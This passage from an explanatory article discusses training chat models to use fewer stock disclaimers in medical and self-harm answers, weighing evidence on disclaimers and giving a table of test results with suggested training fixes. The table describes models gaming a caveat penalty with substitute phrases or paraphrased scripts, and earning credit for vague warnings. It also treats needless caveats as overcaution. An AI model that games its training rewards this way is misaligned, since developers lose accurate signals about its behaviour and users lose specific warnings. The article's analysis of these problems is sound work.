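OpenAI acknowledges that the model also did worse on self-harm in its dynamic evaluations. The reduction in caveats and refusals may have contributed, but the company changed other things too. The score measures forbidden content, so an answer that omitted a useful warning could pass. For the later GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI ran simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A developer could use similar conversations to check whether the model gives a warning when a danger emerges only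 after several messages.

#### Is the decline harmful?

The researchers who measured the decline in disclaimers consider it dangerous. They argue that models can be wrong while sounding authoritative, that even an accurate model can't replace a doctor, and that people may delay treatment as a result. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The MIT Media Lab reports that its researcher Pat Pataranutaporn has warned that people may trust health information too easily without a disclaimer.

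The case for dropping disclaimers is that they get in the way of the answer and may not protect anyone. Reis and colleagues describe the evidence that disclaimers work as inconclusive. One study they cite suggests that disclaimers alone have little effect on what people think or do, while another found that people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. Referrals can also send people to doctors they don't need. Reis and colleagues still consider a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard for a medical answer.

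Omitting the sentence "I am not a doctor" probably does little harm to most people, since they already know they are talking to an AI. Requiring it in every medical answer would bring back a stock caveat that readers learn to skip. Losing a specific warning is much more serious, because a general disclaimer doesn't tell readers that two drugs interact. The study of declining disclaimers didn't measure specific warnings, and nobody seems to have published a count of warnings identified by experts before and after a developer trained a model to use fewer caveats.

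### What to change after the test

A fall in the old phrase can accompany any of the results below, and each calls for a different repair.

| What the developer observes | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| One new phrase does the same job as the old one | The penalty covers the wording but not the move | Describe the move in the penalty, and stop rewarding general signs of care |
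| No new phrase stands out, but the moves keep the same order | The script survives in paraphrase | Train on comparisons between warm stock answers and warm answers written for the user |
| A new habit is just as common in the control copy | The remedy did not cause the habit | Keep the remedy and treat the habit separately |
| The phrase is rare with the system prompt and common without it | The model still has the habit | Look for the reward or training examples that teach it |
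| The phrase returns in the next model | Old answers in the training data, or a surviving reward, may be teaching it again | Filter the data and check the rewards before training another model |
| Banned phrases fall, but repetition or errors increase | Training has damaged the model | Return to an earlier version and use a gentler method |
| Needless caveats fall and needed warnings remain | The remedy works on the subjects tested | Keep it, and test more subjects |
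| Needless caveats and needed warnings both fall | The model has learned to avoid caveats in general | Reward each needed warning by more than the penalty for a caveat |
| Needed warnings remain but become vague | The model still gets credit for a generic warning | Require the answer to name the danger and what to do about it |
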